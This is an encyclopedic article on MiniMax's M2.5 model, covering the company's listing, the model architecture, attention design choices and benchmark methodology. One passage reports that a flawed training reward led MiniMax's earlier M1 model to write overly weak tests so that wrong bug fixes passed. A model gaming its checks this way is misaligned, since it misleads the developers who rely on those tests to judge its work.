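# MiniMax M2.5: the flagship model update released before Lunar New Year 2026

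## MiniMax, its Hong Kong listing and how coding agents are tested

MiniMax, an artificial intelligence company based in Shanghai, released the large language model MiniMax M2.5 in February 2026, a few days before Lunar New Year. The company built the model for programming and office tasks that take many steps, and let anyone download it. The release came about five weeks after MiniMax's shares began trading in Hong Kong.

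### The company and its products

According to Yicai's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, MiniMax started in December 2021. The Cayman Islands holding company that issues its shares dates from June of that year. The founder, Yan Junjie, is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that Yan holds about 25% of the company but controls 71% of the votes, because most of Yan's shares carry ten votes each. The largest outside shareholder is the Chinese technology group Alibaba, whose subsidiaries are also among MiniMax's main suppliers.

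MiniMax makes models for text, video, speech and music. Most of its revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from consumer products, through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Its best-known apps are Talkie, where users chat with virtual characters (the Chinese version is Xingye), and Hailuo AI, which turns written descriptions into video. Developers use the same models through the Open Platform, an application programming interface (API) that lets their programs send requests to the models. In its December 2025 prospectus, MiniMax broke down its revenue for the first nine months of that year as follows.

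| Product | Revenue, US$ million | Share of revenue | Paying users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye | 18.75 | 35.1% | 1,390,400 |
| Hailuo AI | 17.46 | 32.6% | 311,100 |
| Open Platform and other business services | 15.42 | 28.9% | about 2,500 (Open Platform only) |
| MiniMax Audio (speech generation) | 1.05 | 2.0% | 59,800 |
| MiniMax (a general assistant app) | 0.76 | 1.4% | 10,300 |

About three-fifths of the revenue from Talkie and Xingye came from advertising. The two apps' share of the company's revenue halved from almost 70% a year earlier, mainly because Hailuo AI, which had earned nothing in the same months of 2024, grew quickly. Mainland China provided 27% of the company's revenue.

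After paying for the computing that serves its customers, MiniMax kept 4.7% of the revenue from its consumer products as gross profit, compared with 69.4% for the Open Platform and related services. These business services therefore produced about 86% of gross profit from less than a third of revenue. That gives a company known for chat characters and video clips a commercial reason to put effort into models for developers, although the 86% includes profit from video and speech models as well as language models, so it doesn't show how much came from programming.

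In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California, alleging that its Hailuo AI service copied their film characters. MiniMax denies the claims and has estimated that it could owe at most about US$75 million in statutory damages.

### The January 2026 listing

MiniMax's shares began trading on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 9 January 2026. The company listed under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, which is for specialist technology companies that cannot meet the ordinary financial tests. It sold the shares at HK$165 each, the top of its marketed range. The shares opened at HK$235.40 and closed the day at HK$345, according to RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026).

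Reports of the proceeds vary because some count only the main offering. RTHK's figure of HK$4.8 billion is the price multiplied by the 29,197,600 shares in that offering, before costs. The underwriters also used their full option to take up 4,379,640 more shares at the same price, which brings the gross total to the HK$5.54 billion reported in TechNode's *MiniMax lists in Hong Kong as largest IPO* (2026). After fees and expenses, MiniMax received about HK$5.29 billion. It plans to spend 90% of this on research and development by the end of 2030, mostly on its models.

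The latest accounts available to buyers of the shares ran to September 2025. In the nine months to that date, MiniMax lost US$512.0 million on revenue of US$53.4 million, compared with a loss of US$465.2 million in all of 2024. Of the nine-month loss, US$313.5 million was an accounting charge that used no cash. Earlier investors held preferred shares, which the accounts treated as a liability. That liability grew as MiniMax's valuation rose, and the increase was counted as a loss. The preferred shares were due to become ordinary shares on listing, which would end these charges. Excluding this item, share-based pay and listing costs, MiniMax lost US$186.3 million. It spent US$180.3 million on research and development, more than three times its revenue, and most of that went on rented computing for training.

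### Tokens, agents and open weights

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, units that are often parts of words. Developers usually pay by the token, with separate prices for what the model reads and what it writes. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. MiniMax's M1 model of June 2025 had a window of up to one million tokens.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. Given a task, the model writes a tool call, such as a terminal command or a request to open a web page. Software called the harness, or scaffold, carries out the call and returns the result as text. The model uses the result to choose its next call, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit. The harness also supplies the tools, runs the loop and controls what stays in the context window. A trajectory is the full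 record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its calls and their results.

Long trajectories are expensive because each call to the model includes all the earlier steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the trajectory is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps. That fits in many context windows, but the model has taken in about 2.5 million tokens over the whole run. Servers can store and reuse part of that work, but speed and price per token still matter much more for an agent than for a chatbot answering one question.

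One way to lower the cost is to use a mixture-of-experts model. A model's parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts. A "dense" model uses practically all of them to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token through only a few. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, needs roughly as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 10 billion. It still needs enough memory for all 200 billion, because the next token may go to different experts. MiniMax has used this design in its text models since early 2024.

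A model's parameters are also called weights, and a model has open weights if anyone may download them. Users can then run the model on their own machines or train it further, subject to any conditions in the licence. Companies often call such models open-source, as MiniMax does, but the download may not include the training data or the code used to train the model.

Models first learn by predicting text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader assigns each attempt a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the better-rewarded ones more likely. For an agent, an attempt is a whole trajectory, which may include hundreds of tool calls before the agent receives any reward. Programming suits this method because a grader can run the finished code to see whether it works.

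### One SWE-bench Verified task

*SWE-bench*, the benchmark that developers of coding models have quoted most often, also tests code by running it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected its 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Each problem pairs an issue, usually a bug report, with the pull request, or proposed change, that resolved it. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers judged fair.

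One of them concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the bug report, which is only a few lines long. SymPy's `kernS` function turns text into an algebraic expression. When the user gave it the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, it crashed with the error that the variable `kern` had been "referenced before assignment", meaning that Python had reached a line that reads `kern` before any line had given it a value.

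The model receives this report and the repository, which contains all of SymPy's files as they were before the repair. It has to find the function, work out why this input leaves `kern` without a value, and edit the code. It is not given the original programmers' repair or the tests used to grade its answer. It submits a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add.

Grading is automatic. A program applies the patch to the old repository and runs two groups of tests. Those in the first group failed before the original repair and passed after it, and must now pass with the model's patch. For the SymPy task the crucial line is this:

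`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

The test calls the function with the text from the bug report and compares the result with the correct expression. A patch that suppressed the error message and returned nothing would fail, but one written quite differently from the original repair would pass if the function returned the right expression.

The other tests passed both before and after the original repair, and they must keep passing. If a patch made `kernS` handle this fraction but broke its handling of other expressions, these tests might catch the damage, but only if they cover the affected behaviour. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves, so each of the 500 tasks is worth 0.2 percentage points.

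Hidden tests are fair only if a programmer could tell from the report what they require. OpenAI describes a task in the original SWE-bench that fails this standard, taken from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The reporter pointed out that a function ignored one of its settings, and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required the function to issue a warning whose exact wording the project's programmers chose later, in a discussion the model could not read, so a sensible repair would almost certainly have failed.

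To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 of the problems. Three people rated each problem, and it was excluded if any of them raised a serious objection to the description or the tests. The screening removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of these were probably sound. The final 500 came from the remainder.

Most of these tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the developers expected 39% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. All the repairs are public, so a model may have been trained on some of them.

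### Why the harness changes the score

The rules specify the task and the tests but not the harness. One harness may give the model only a terminal. SWE-agent, which Brand and Denain describe, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, a search tool, and an editor that checks new code for mistakes. Such tools can keep a model from filling its context window with irrelevant files or submitting code that won't run.

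A harness can also lower a model's score. In Brand and Denain's own runs, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, and each such error made the model fail the task, whether or not it could have repaired the bug. Model developers tune their models to some harnesses more than others, so a model may do well with its maker's tools and worse with someone else's. A harness can also have the model write several patches and then select one, which raises both the score and the cost. A programmer who asks a coding tool for one repair gets something closer to a single attempt.

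The harness can change a model's score greatly. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4 had solved about ten times as many problems in a smaller version of SWE-bench with one harness as with an early one that searched for relevant files and put them in the prompt. A year later Brand and Denain scored a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about 25 percentage points below the company's own figure, which came from a different harness. Newer models may be less sensitive to the harness, but two models' scores are still comparable only if the harness and the number of attempts are the same.

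For this reason the SWE-bench team also has a "bash only" comparison (Bash is a standard command-line program), which is meant to compare the models themselves. Its main leaderboard mixes simple agents with elaborate systems that make several attempts and review them. Epoch AI runs its own tests, using the 484 tasks that work reliably on its computers. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so results from before that month are not directly comparable with later ones.

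## October to December 2025: the M2 and M2.1 models

MiniMax developed M2.5 from M2, which it released on 27 October 2025. The company had been building agents to help its own staff with jobs such as programming, processing user feedback and screening job applications. In its launch announcement, MiniMax said no existing model suited this work because the best foreign models were expensive and fairly slow, and the cheaper Chinese ones did not perform as well.

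MiniMax charged developers US$0.30 per million input tokens and US$1.20 per million output tokens for M2, which generated about 100 tokens per second. By MiniMax's own comparison, M2 cost 8% as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and was nearly twice as fast. MiniMax released an improved version, M2.1, on 23 December.

### The design of M2

MiniMax did not publish the full design of M2 until May 2026, in the technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. M2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for each token. Text passes through 62 layers in order. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then eight of the layer's 256 experts process each token.

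MiniMax trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens. The first 19.9 trillion contained a larger share of code, mathematics and science than ordinary text does. Over the remaining 9.3 trillion, MiniMax lengthened the context window in stages from 8,000 tokens to about 192,000, partly by training on long PDF documents and on code files joined end to end. The final window is less than a fifth as long as M1's.

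### How a token reaches its experts

Inside a layer, M2 represents each token as a list of 3,072 numbers. The model's code on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, shows how the router uses that list:

1. The router multiplies the list by a matrix of learned weights, which gives one raw score for each of the 256 experts.
2. It turns each raw score *x* into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)).
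3. It adds a small correction, called a bias, to each expert's number and picks the eight experts with the highest totals.
4. It goes back to the numbers without the biases and divides each of the chosen eight by their sum, so that the eight shares add up to 1.
5. The eight experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together in proportion to those shares.

Suppose a smaller model had three experts and chose two. If their sigmoid values were 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55, and only the third had a bias, of 0.10, the totals would be 0.80, 0.60 and 0.65. The router would therefore choose the first and third experts instead of the first and second. Their shares of the result, calculated without the bias, would be 0.80/1.35 and 0.55/1.35, or about 59% and 41%.

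This correction spreads tokens more evenly across the experts. Experts usually run on different processors, so one that receives too many tokens can delay the rest. The sigmoid scores each expert independently. Many earlier models used softmax, a function that makes all the scores add up to 1, so one expert's score can rise only if others fall.

Each layer has its own experts, so a token passes through 496 of the model's 15,872 experts, or about 3%. Each token uses a slightly larger share of the parameters, 4.3%, because it also uses the attention parameters.

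MiniMax trained two smaller models to test whether many small experts work better than a few large ones. Both had 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One had 32 experts per layer and used two at a time, while the other had 128 smaller experts per layer and used eight. The second design raises the number of possible expert combinations in a layer from 496 to about 1.4 trillion.

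The model with smaller experts scored 24.1 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 19.6 for the other model. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, it scored 32.5 compared with 29.7. It scored less than one point higher on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. The comparison is well controlled, but the models were less than a tenth of M2's size, and MiniMax reported no such test at full scale.

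### Predicting several tokens at once

A language model normally generates one token per pass through its layers. Much of each pass is spent fetching parameters from memory, so checking several proposed tokens together often takes only a little longer than generating one. M2's design takes advantage of this with multi-token prediction, in which small extra modules guess the next few tokens and the main model checks them.

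With three modules, M2 drafts three tokens. The main model checks all three in a single run, accepts those before the first one it rejects, and generates the next token itself. If it accepts two, that run produces three tokens instead of one. Text quality stays the same because the main model accepts or generates every token.

MiniMax began training with one module and later expanded to three, starting the new ones with weights copied from the main model. Modules that started from random values learned more slowly and temporarily made the main model worse. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka writes that the original M2 has one module, while M2.5 and its successor have three. He also notes that users get the extra speed only if their server software supports the feature.

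Learning to predict further ahead may also improve the main model. In the small-scale trials, adding one module raised the MATH score from 19.6 to 21.3. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes the improvement as consistent across benchmarks, but most of the other gains were under half a point, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 39.8 to 39.7.

### The return to full attention

M2's use of full attention was a more surprising choice. Full attention compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The server also has to store data about every earlier token. According to vLLM's guide to running the model, *MiniMax M2*, this data takes up 240 gigabytes per million tokens, on top of about 220 gigabytes for the weights. A single trajectory that filled M2's context window would need about 47 gigabytes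 for this data.

MiniMax's earlier models avoided much of this computation. MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with layers of Lightning Attention, and M1 also used Lightning Attention. Lightning Attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work for each new token in those layers stays about the same as the text gets longer. Returning to full attention in every layer seemed to conflict with the company's goal of cheap agents, and developers asked why MiniMax had done it.

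Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained the choice of full attention in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, published three days after the release. When MiniMax was developing Text-01, the hybrid matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, but at a larger scale it proved clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts to reach an answer. MiniMax then devised tests for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But Sun could not tell whether those tests would still predict performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other undiscovered faults.

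Linear attention, the family that includes Lightning Attention, was also more sensitive to the low-precision numbers that servers use to save memory. It lacked good support for prefix caching, which lets a server reuse its work on the earlier steps of a trajectory. For an agent, losing the cache could cancel out much of what linear attention saved.

For M2, MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention, which lets a token draw only on a fixed number of the tokens just before it. The team took a model with full attention, changed part of its attention to sliding windows, and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives scores for a version with full attention throughout and for a hybrid:

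| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| **Before fine-tuning** | | |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER CWE, 32K (finding the commonest words in a long list) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER CWE, 128K (the same task, four times as long) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB (translation into English, using reference material in the prompt) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| **After fine-tuning** | | |
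| SWE-bench Verified | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| τ²-Bench telecom (customer service with tools) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench retail (customer service with tools) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| xbench-DeepSearch (research on the web) | 58.0 | 63.0 |

The two RULER CWE results are the clearest evidence for full attention, because only the length changed between them. The models tied at 32,000 tokens, but the hybrid scored 18 points lower at 128,000. Full attention won five of the seven agent tests, including SWE-bench Verified by the equivalent of about 22 tasks, and lost the other two by around five points each. All these figures are from experimental versions, which is why the SWE-bench scores are well below the 69.4 that MiniMax reported for the finished M2.

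The experiment also tested only the conversion of an existing model to sliding windows. Sun explained the failure by saying that a model develops its ways of finding distant information early in pre-training, and later training can hardly change them. A model that used sliding windows from the beginning might therefore do better, and Sun recommended studying several models that mix full and sliding-window attention, including Google's Gemma. Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, objected to the conclusion, then popular online, that MiniMax had shown efficient attention to be a dead end. MiniMax had not claimed this, and it returned to a more efficient form of attention in 2026 with M3, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

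### Interleaved thinking

M2 writes out its reasoning before it answers or calls a tool. Some models do nearly all of their reasoning at the start of a task, but M2 reasons again after each tool result, which MiniMax calls interleaved thinking. M2 works best if it can reread its earlier reasoning. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* says that early versions performed inconsistently as agents, and that discussions with two outside professors, Junxian He and Wenhu Chen, helped lead the company to interleaved thinking.

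On the SymPy bug described earlier, M2 might open the file and reason that one branch of `kernS` never gives `kern` a value, that a certain repair would break other expressions, and that it should try a different one. It then calls a tool to edit the file. On the next call to the model, a harness that supports interleaved thinking sends back the reasoning, the tool call and the result. A harness that strips the reasoning sends only the tool call and the result, so M2 has a record of the edit but not of its reasons for making it or for rejecting the first repair. It has to work them out again and may reach a different conclusion.

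Many harnesses did strip the reasoning. A week after the launch, MiniMax (2025) blamed this partly on Chat Completions, a widely used format for sending requests to models that OpenAI introduced. The format had no way to return earlier reasoning to the model. Anthropic's format did, but many programs left the reasoning out anyway. MiniMax added a field for it to its own version of the OpenAI format, and published M2's scores with and without the earlier reasoning:

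| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (questions that require several steps and tools) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |

The differences were large for web research and customer service. For repairing bugs the gain was only 2.2 points, the smallest of the five, although *The MiniMax-M2 Series* later named software engineering among the tasks that benefited most. A programmer can often recover the state of a repair by reading the code and running the tests again, and a model may be able to do the same. The comparison also used a model that MiniMax had trained to work with its earlier reasoning, so it shows how much M2 loses when a harness removes that text, but not how well M2 would have done if MiniMax had trained it to work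 without it.

### How M2 scored

MiniMax reported that M2 scored 69.4 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 77.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 74.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 67.8 for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2. It took the other companies' scores from their own reports, so the harnesses differed. M2 compared better on Terminal-Bench, scoring 46.3 against 43.8 for GPT-5 and 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. MiniMax acknowledged in its launch announcement that M2 was slightly behind the best foreign models in programming. In *MiniMax M2 & Agent*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called M2 very promising and judged its reported scores comparable to those of Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's predecessor to Sonnet 4.5.

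M2 also did well in outside testing by Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines ten benchmarks. It scored 61, a record for an open-weight model, compared with 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 69 for GPT-5. According to the firm's *MiniMax M2 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), M2 was strongest at using tools and following instructions, and might be weaker than other leading open-weight models at some general tasks. The firm has since replaced three of the ten tests, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains. M2's 61 cannot be compared with scores on the new version, which are much lower; the leading model had 51 when that version was introduced.

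M2 was also unusually wordy, using 120 million tokens to complete the index, which tied it with xAI's Grok 4 for the most of any model. That output would cost about US$144 at MiniMax's price. M2 was still much cheaper to run than many leading models, but the difference was smaller than its price per token suggested. Longer answers also take more time, which offsets some of the advantage of generating 100 tokens per second.

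Developers adopted M2 quickly, and by 2 November it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. MiniMax was still offering M2 free of charge then, which probably increased its use.

### M2.1 and programming beyond Python

With M2.1, MiniMax focused on programming languages that developers of coding models had tended to neglect. Every SWE-bench task is in Python, but companies also rely on Java, Go, Rust, C++ and other languages. MiniMax (2025) also promised better Android and iOS apps, shorter reasoning and more reliable work in different harnesses.

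Training on these languages was harder to set up. A Java project, for example, may need a particular version of the language's tools, a build program and many outside libraries, and one wrong version can stop the code from running. MiniMax reports in *M2.1* (2026) that it used coding agents to help build more than 100,000 working environments, each with the code, a problem description and tests, from GitHub projects in over ten languages.

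The scores MiniMax published for M2.1 suggest that this worked. The table gives the scores for which M2 and M2.1 used the same harness, which was Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool), Droid (a commercial rival), or mini-swe-agent (a deliberately simple program).

| Benchmark | Harness | M2 | M2.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Code | 56.5 | 72.5 | 68.0 |
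| Multi-SWE-bench (also several languages) | Claude Code | 36.2 | 49.4 | 44.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Droid | 68.1 | 71.3 | 72.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-swe-agent | 61.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests that expose a bug) | Claude Code | 32.8 | 69.3 | 69.5 |

M2.1 gained 16 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and only three to six on the Python tasks, as expected from the change in training. MiniMax's headline result, a rise from 69.4 to 74.0 on SWE-bench Verified, is less informative because MiniMax tested M2 in a harness based on OpenHands and M2.1 in Claude Code. The harness may explain part of the difference.

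The large improvement on SWT-bench was in writing tests, which M1 had done poorly. MiniMax had used M1 in a harness that generated several repairs for a bug and chose among them using tests M1 had written. A badly designed reward in training had led M1 to write tests that were too simple, so many wrong repairs passed. For M2.1, MiniMax created many training examples about writing tests.

M2.1's result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version of the command-line benchmark, needs more caution. MiniMax reported 47.9 for M2.1 and 30.0 for M2, but it had removed the time limits for M2.1 and repaired faults in some test environments. The models' Hugging Face pages also list scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard, which show no improvement, with 30 for M2 and 29.2 for M2.1.

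MiniMax also trained M2.1 to cope better with harnesses that discard earlier reasoning, though it still advised developers to keep that reasoning. M2.1 also seems to have been less wordy than M2. AIgazine's *MiniMax M2.1 climbs into top 5 open-weights AI models* cited an Intelligence Index score of 64 and a total of about 90 million output tokens, a quarter fewer than M2 used. (Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a lower count of about 58 million in February, based on the newer version of the index.) Even so, MiniMax acknowledged in January 2026 that M2.1 sometimes read the same file repeatedly or ran unnecessary tests, and it made solving problems in fewer steps one of its aims for the year.

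## February 2026: the update reported as M2.2 and released as M2.5

About six weeks after M2.1 came out, Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* reported that MiniMax and its Beijing rival Zhipu AI would both update their flagship models within two weeks. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year*, Zhipu was working on GLM-5, with improvements in creative writing, programming and logical reasoning, while MiniMax was preparing M2.2, "which focuses on parallel programming capabilities". The quoted words are The Decoder's paraphrase, so the *Post* may have put it differently.

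The Decoder's summary was online by 2 February 2026, and two weeks from then was 16 February, the day before Lunar New Year. Both companies released their models on 11 February, within the forecast period. Zhipu's model had the expected name, but MiniMax's was called M2.5 rather than M2.2.

### The race before the holiday

Chinese AI companies hurried to release models that month largely because of DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou. A year earlier, its V3 and R1 models had surprised the industry, and its assistant had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store. According to The Standard's *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock*, many companies now expected DeepSeek to release V4 and wanted to take some of the attention, or at least not be surprised again.

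DeepSeek did not release V4 before the holiday. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* describes DeepSeek as the one exception among the leading Chinese laboratories, nearly all of which had rushed out new flagships. DeepSeek did lengthen its chatbot's context window from 128,000 tokens to one million. A source had already told the *Post* that DeepSeek's next major model would have a trillion parameters and that its growing size had slowed the training.

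The holiday also offered a large audience in China. The Star's *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt China's AI model race ahead of New Year* (2026) reports that the big technology groups were giving away hundreds of millions of dollars to attract chatbot users. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the main sponsor of the state broadcaster's New Year gala. Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan (about US$400 million) on coupons for shopping through its Qwen app.

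MiniMax had less to gain from Chinese households, since it earned only about a quarter of its revenue in mainland China and put M2.5 on its overseas site first. It was competing more directly for developers, who had several other new models to choose from:

- Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2.5, which has one trillion parameters, on 27 January, according to Intelligibberish's *Five Chinese AI Labs Are Launching Major Models Before Lunar New Year* (2026).
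- Zhipu had let developers try GLM-5 anonymously under the name Pony Alpha. World Internet Conference (2026) reports that its programming ability set off widespread guessing about who had made it.
- Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 came with a hosted version that accepts up to one million tokens, as *Qwen announces new open-weights flagship update* describes.
- ByteDance was preparing Doubao 2.0 for its chatbot of the same name, the most popular in China by number of active users.

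### The release, 11 to 13 February

MiniMax released M2.5 in stages. It made the model available on its overseas agent website on the evening of Wednesday 11 February, Reuters reported that day. It published the announcement on 12 February. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, the model's Hugging Face repository dates from the same day, but the licence inside it gives 13 February as the release date. Lunar New Year fell on Tuesday 17 February.

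Sources disagree about when people could first download the weights. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5* (2026) gives 12 February, and AI Insight Log's *Open-Source MiniMax M2.5 Hits New Year Eve* gives 13 February. Both dates may refer to the same upload, because a company can create a repository hours before it uploads the files, and the morning of 13 February in Shanghai was the evening of 12 February in New York. The blogger mlabonne (2026), writing after the announcement, noted that MiniMax described the weights as "fully open-sourced" but had not yet posted them. Reuters called M2.5 an open-source model on 11 February, when people could use it only through MiniMax's own service.

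Dates for GLM-5 vary in the same way. Reuters gives 11 February, and the Bloomberg report in The Star gives 12 February. The Hong Kong financial site Finet places the release late on 11 February, which probably explains the difference.

That night, Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS released the new generation flagship model GLM-5* (2026) noted that neither MiniMax nor Zhipu (listed as Knowledge Atlas) had yet fully published its technical details, and that developers still had to check how well the models worked. MiniMax promised a separate article on its reinforcement learning.

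### What happened to M2.2

In the announcement, MiniMax lists the models it had released since late October as M2, M2.1 and M2.5. It does not mention M2.2, and neither MiniMax nor the press coverage of the release explains why the number changed.

The press used the name M2.2 until the release. On 10 February, Intelligibberish was still expecting M2.2. A day later, Wallstreetcn reported the launch of "Minimax 2.5" and described 2.2 as the previous version, released just over a month before, which conflicts with MiniMax's own list. The writer probably meant M2.1, which was then seven weeks old.

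Most likely the *Post* had heard about the model that became M2.5. Olive Song, a MiniMax engineer, said on the podcast ThursdAI that the company trained M2.5 over about two months, according to VentureBeat. Training must therefore have begun by about mid-December and would have been nearly finished when the *Post*'s story appeared. MiniMax had no time to train a different model in the nine or ten days left before the release. It could still have planned to release an earlier version from the same training under the name M2.2, then decided to wait for a better one.

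M2.5 has the same architecture as M2 and improved through further training, so the larger version number does not reflect a new design. MiniMax wrote that its models were improving faster than it had expected. That would fit a late decision to skip a few numbers, but MiniMax did not make that connection.

### Two meanings of "parallel programming"

To a programmer, parallel programming normally means writing software in which several parts run at the same time, for example on different processor cores. This is hard to do correctly. Suppose a shop's website has counted 10 orders, and two customers order at the same moment. Two parts of the program each read 10, add one, and write back 11, so the count is 11 when it should be 12.

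Such a fault appears only under certain timings, so a program may pass an ordinary test and fail a week later. A benchmark for this skill would need to run each program many times or force those timings to occur. It might also measure whether the program runs faster with more cores.

The phrase could also describe how an agent works, whatever kind of code it writes. In parallel tool calling, the model issues several independent tool calls without waiting for each to finish. An agent repairing the SymPy bug might open the file that contains `kernS`, search the repository for other code that uses the function, and list the existing tests. These steps don't depend on each other, so if each takes two seconds, the agent waits about six seconds when it makes the calls one by one and about two when it makes them together. Making them together also takes one model turn instead of three. But the agent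 cannot edit the function and test the edit at the same time, because the test needs the changed file.

Used more loosely, the phrase could mean several agents working on different parts of a program at once. The idea was current among MiniMax's competitors. Recode China AI, for example, notes that Kimi K2.5 uses parallel agents.

MiniMax's announcement fits parallel tool calling best. It contains the word "parallel" once, where MiniMax lists "parallel tool calling" among the improvements that helped M2.5 finish programming tasks sooner than M2.1. MiniMax also rewarded the model during training for finishing sooner, and Raschka points out that such a reward can favour making independent calls together.

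The announcement includes no measure of how well M2.5 writes concurrent code. Its coding benchmarks cover repairing bugs, working at the command line and building whole applications. Some of those tasks may involve programs with several parts running at once, particularly in languages such as Go and Rust, but MiniMax gives no separate score for them. If the *Post* meant "parallel programming" in its usual technical sense, MiniMax published no evidence for the ability the newspaper singled out. More likely, somebody between the company and The Decoder's summary used the term loosely for an agent that programs by doing several things at once.

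### The two versions and MiniMax Agent

MiniMax offered the model through its API in two versions, M2.5 and M2.5-Lightning, which it describes as identical in capability. The standard version generates 50 tokens per second, and Lightning generates 100 at twice the price per token. People who download the weights get a single model, and its speed depends on their own hardware and software.

On the model's Hugging Face page, MiniMax recommends four programs for running it, including vLLM and SGLang, which many companies use to serve open-weight models. MiniMax also offers the weights on ModelScope, a similar Chinese site. NVIDIA added M2.5 to its catalogue of hosted models on 26 February. M2.5's context window is the same length as M2's, and much shorter than the million tokens that Alibaba and DeepSeek offered in their hosted services at the time.

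For people who do not program, MiniMax put M2.5 into MiniMax Agent, a service that carries out tasks such as writing reports and preparing spreadsheets. The company also added Office Skills, which are ready-made abilities for particular kinds of file. In MAX mode, the agent recognises the file type and loads the right Skill, so a user who asks for changes to a PowerPoint presentation does not have to choose one.

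Users can combine these Skills with knowledge of their own field to make an Expert, a reusable version of the agent for one kind of job. In MiniMax's example of industry research, the user combines an established research procedure with the Word Skill. The agent then collects the data, organises the analysis according to that procedure and produces a formatted report. For a financial Expert, the user might supply a company's rules for building models in Excel, and the agent would build the model and check it against those rules.

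MiniMax reported that users had already made more than 10,000 Experts. That count shows interest in the feature, but it doesn't measure regular use or the quality of the Experts' work. The Skills are part of MiniMax Agent, so a company that runs the model on its own machines has to provide its own tools for office files.

MiniMax also reported that M2.5 completed 30% of the company's tasks without help, in departments from research to finance, and generated 80% of the code newly committed to its projects. It did not explain how it counted tasks or say how much of the code its staff had corrected before committing it.

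### The licence

The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises "intelligence too cheap to meter"* reports that MiniMax released the model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays in place. The actual terms are stricter and span two documents.

M2.5 has a modified MIT licence, which is linked from the model's Hugging Face page. According to VentureBeat, the main addition requires anyone who uses M2.5 or a customised version of it commercially to "prominently display 'MiniMax M2.5'" in the product's user interface. A company could therefore build a paid coding assistant on the model without owing MiniMax a fee, but it would have to show the model's name to customers.

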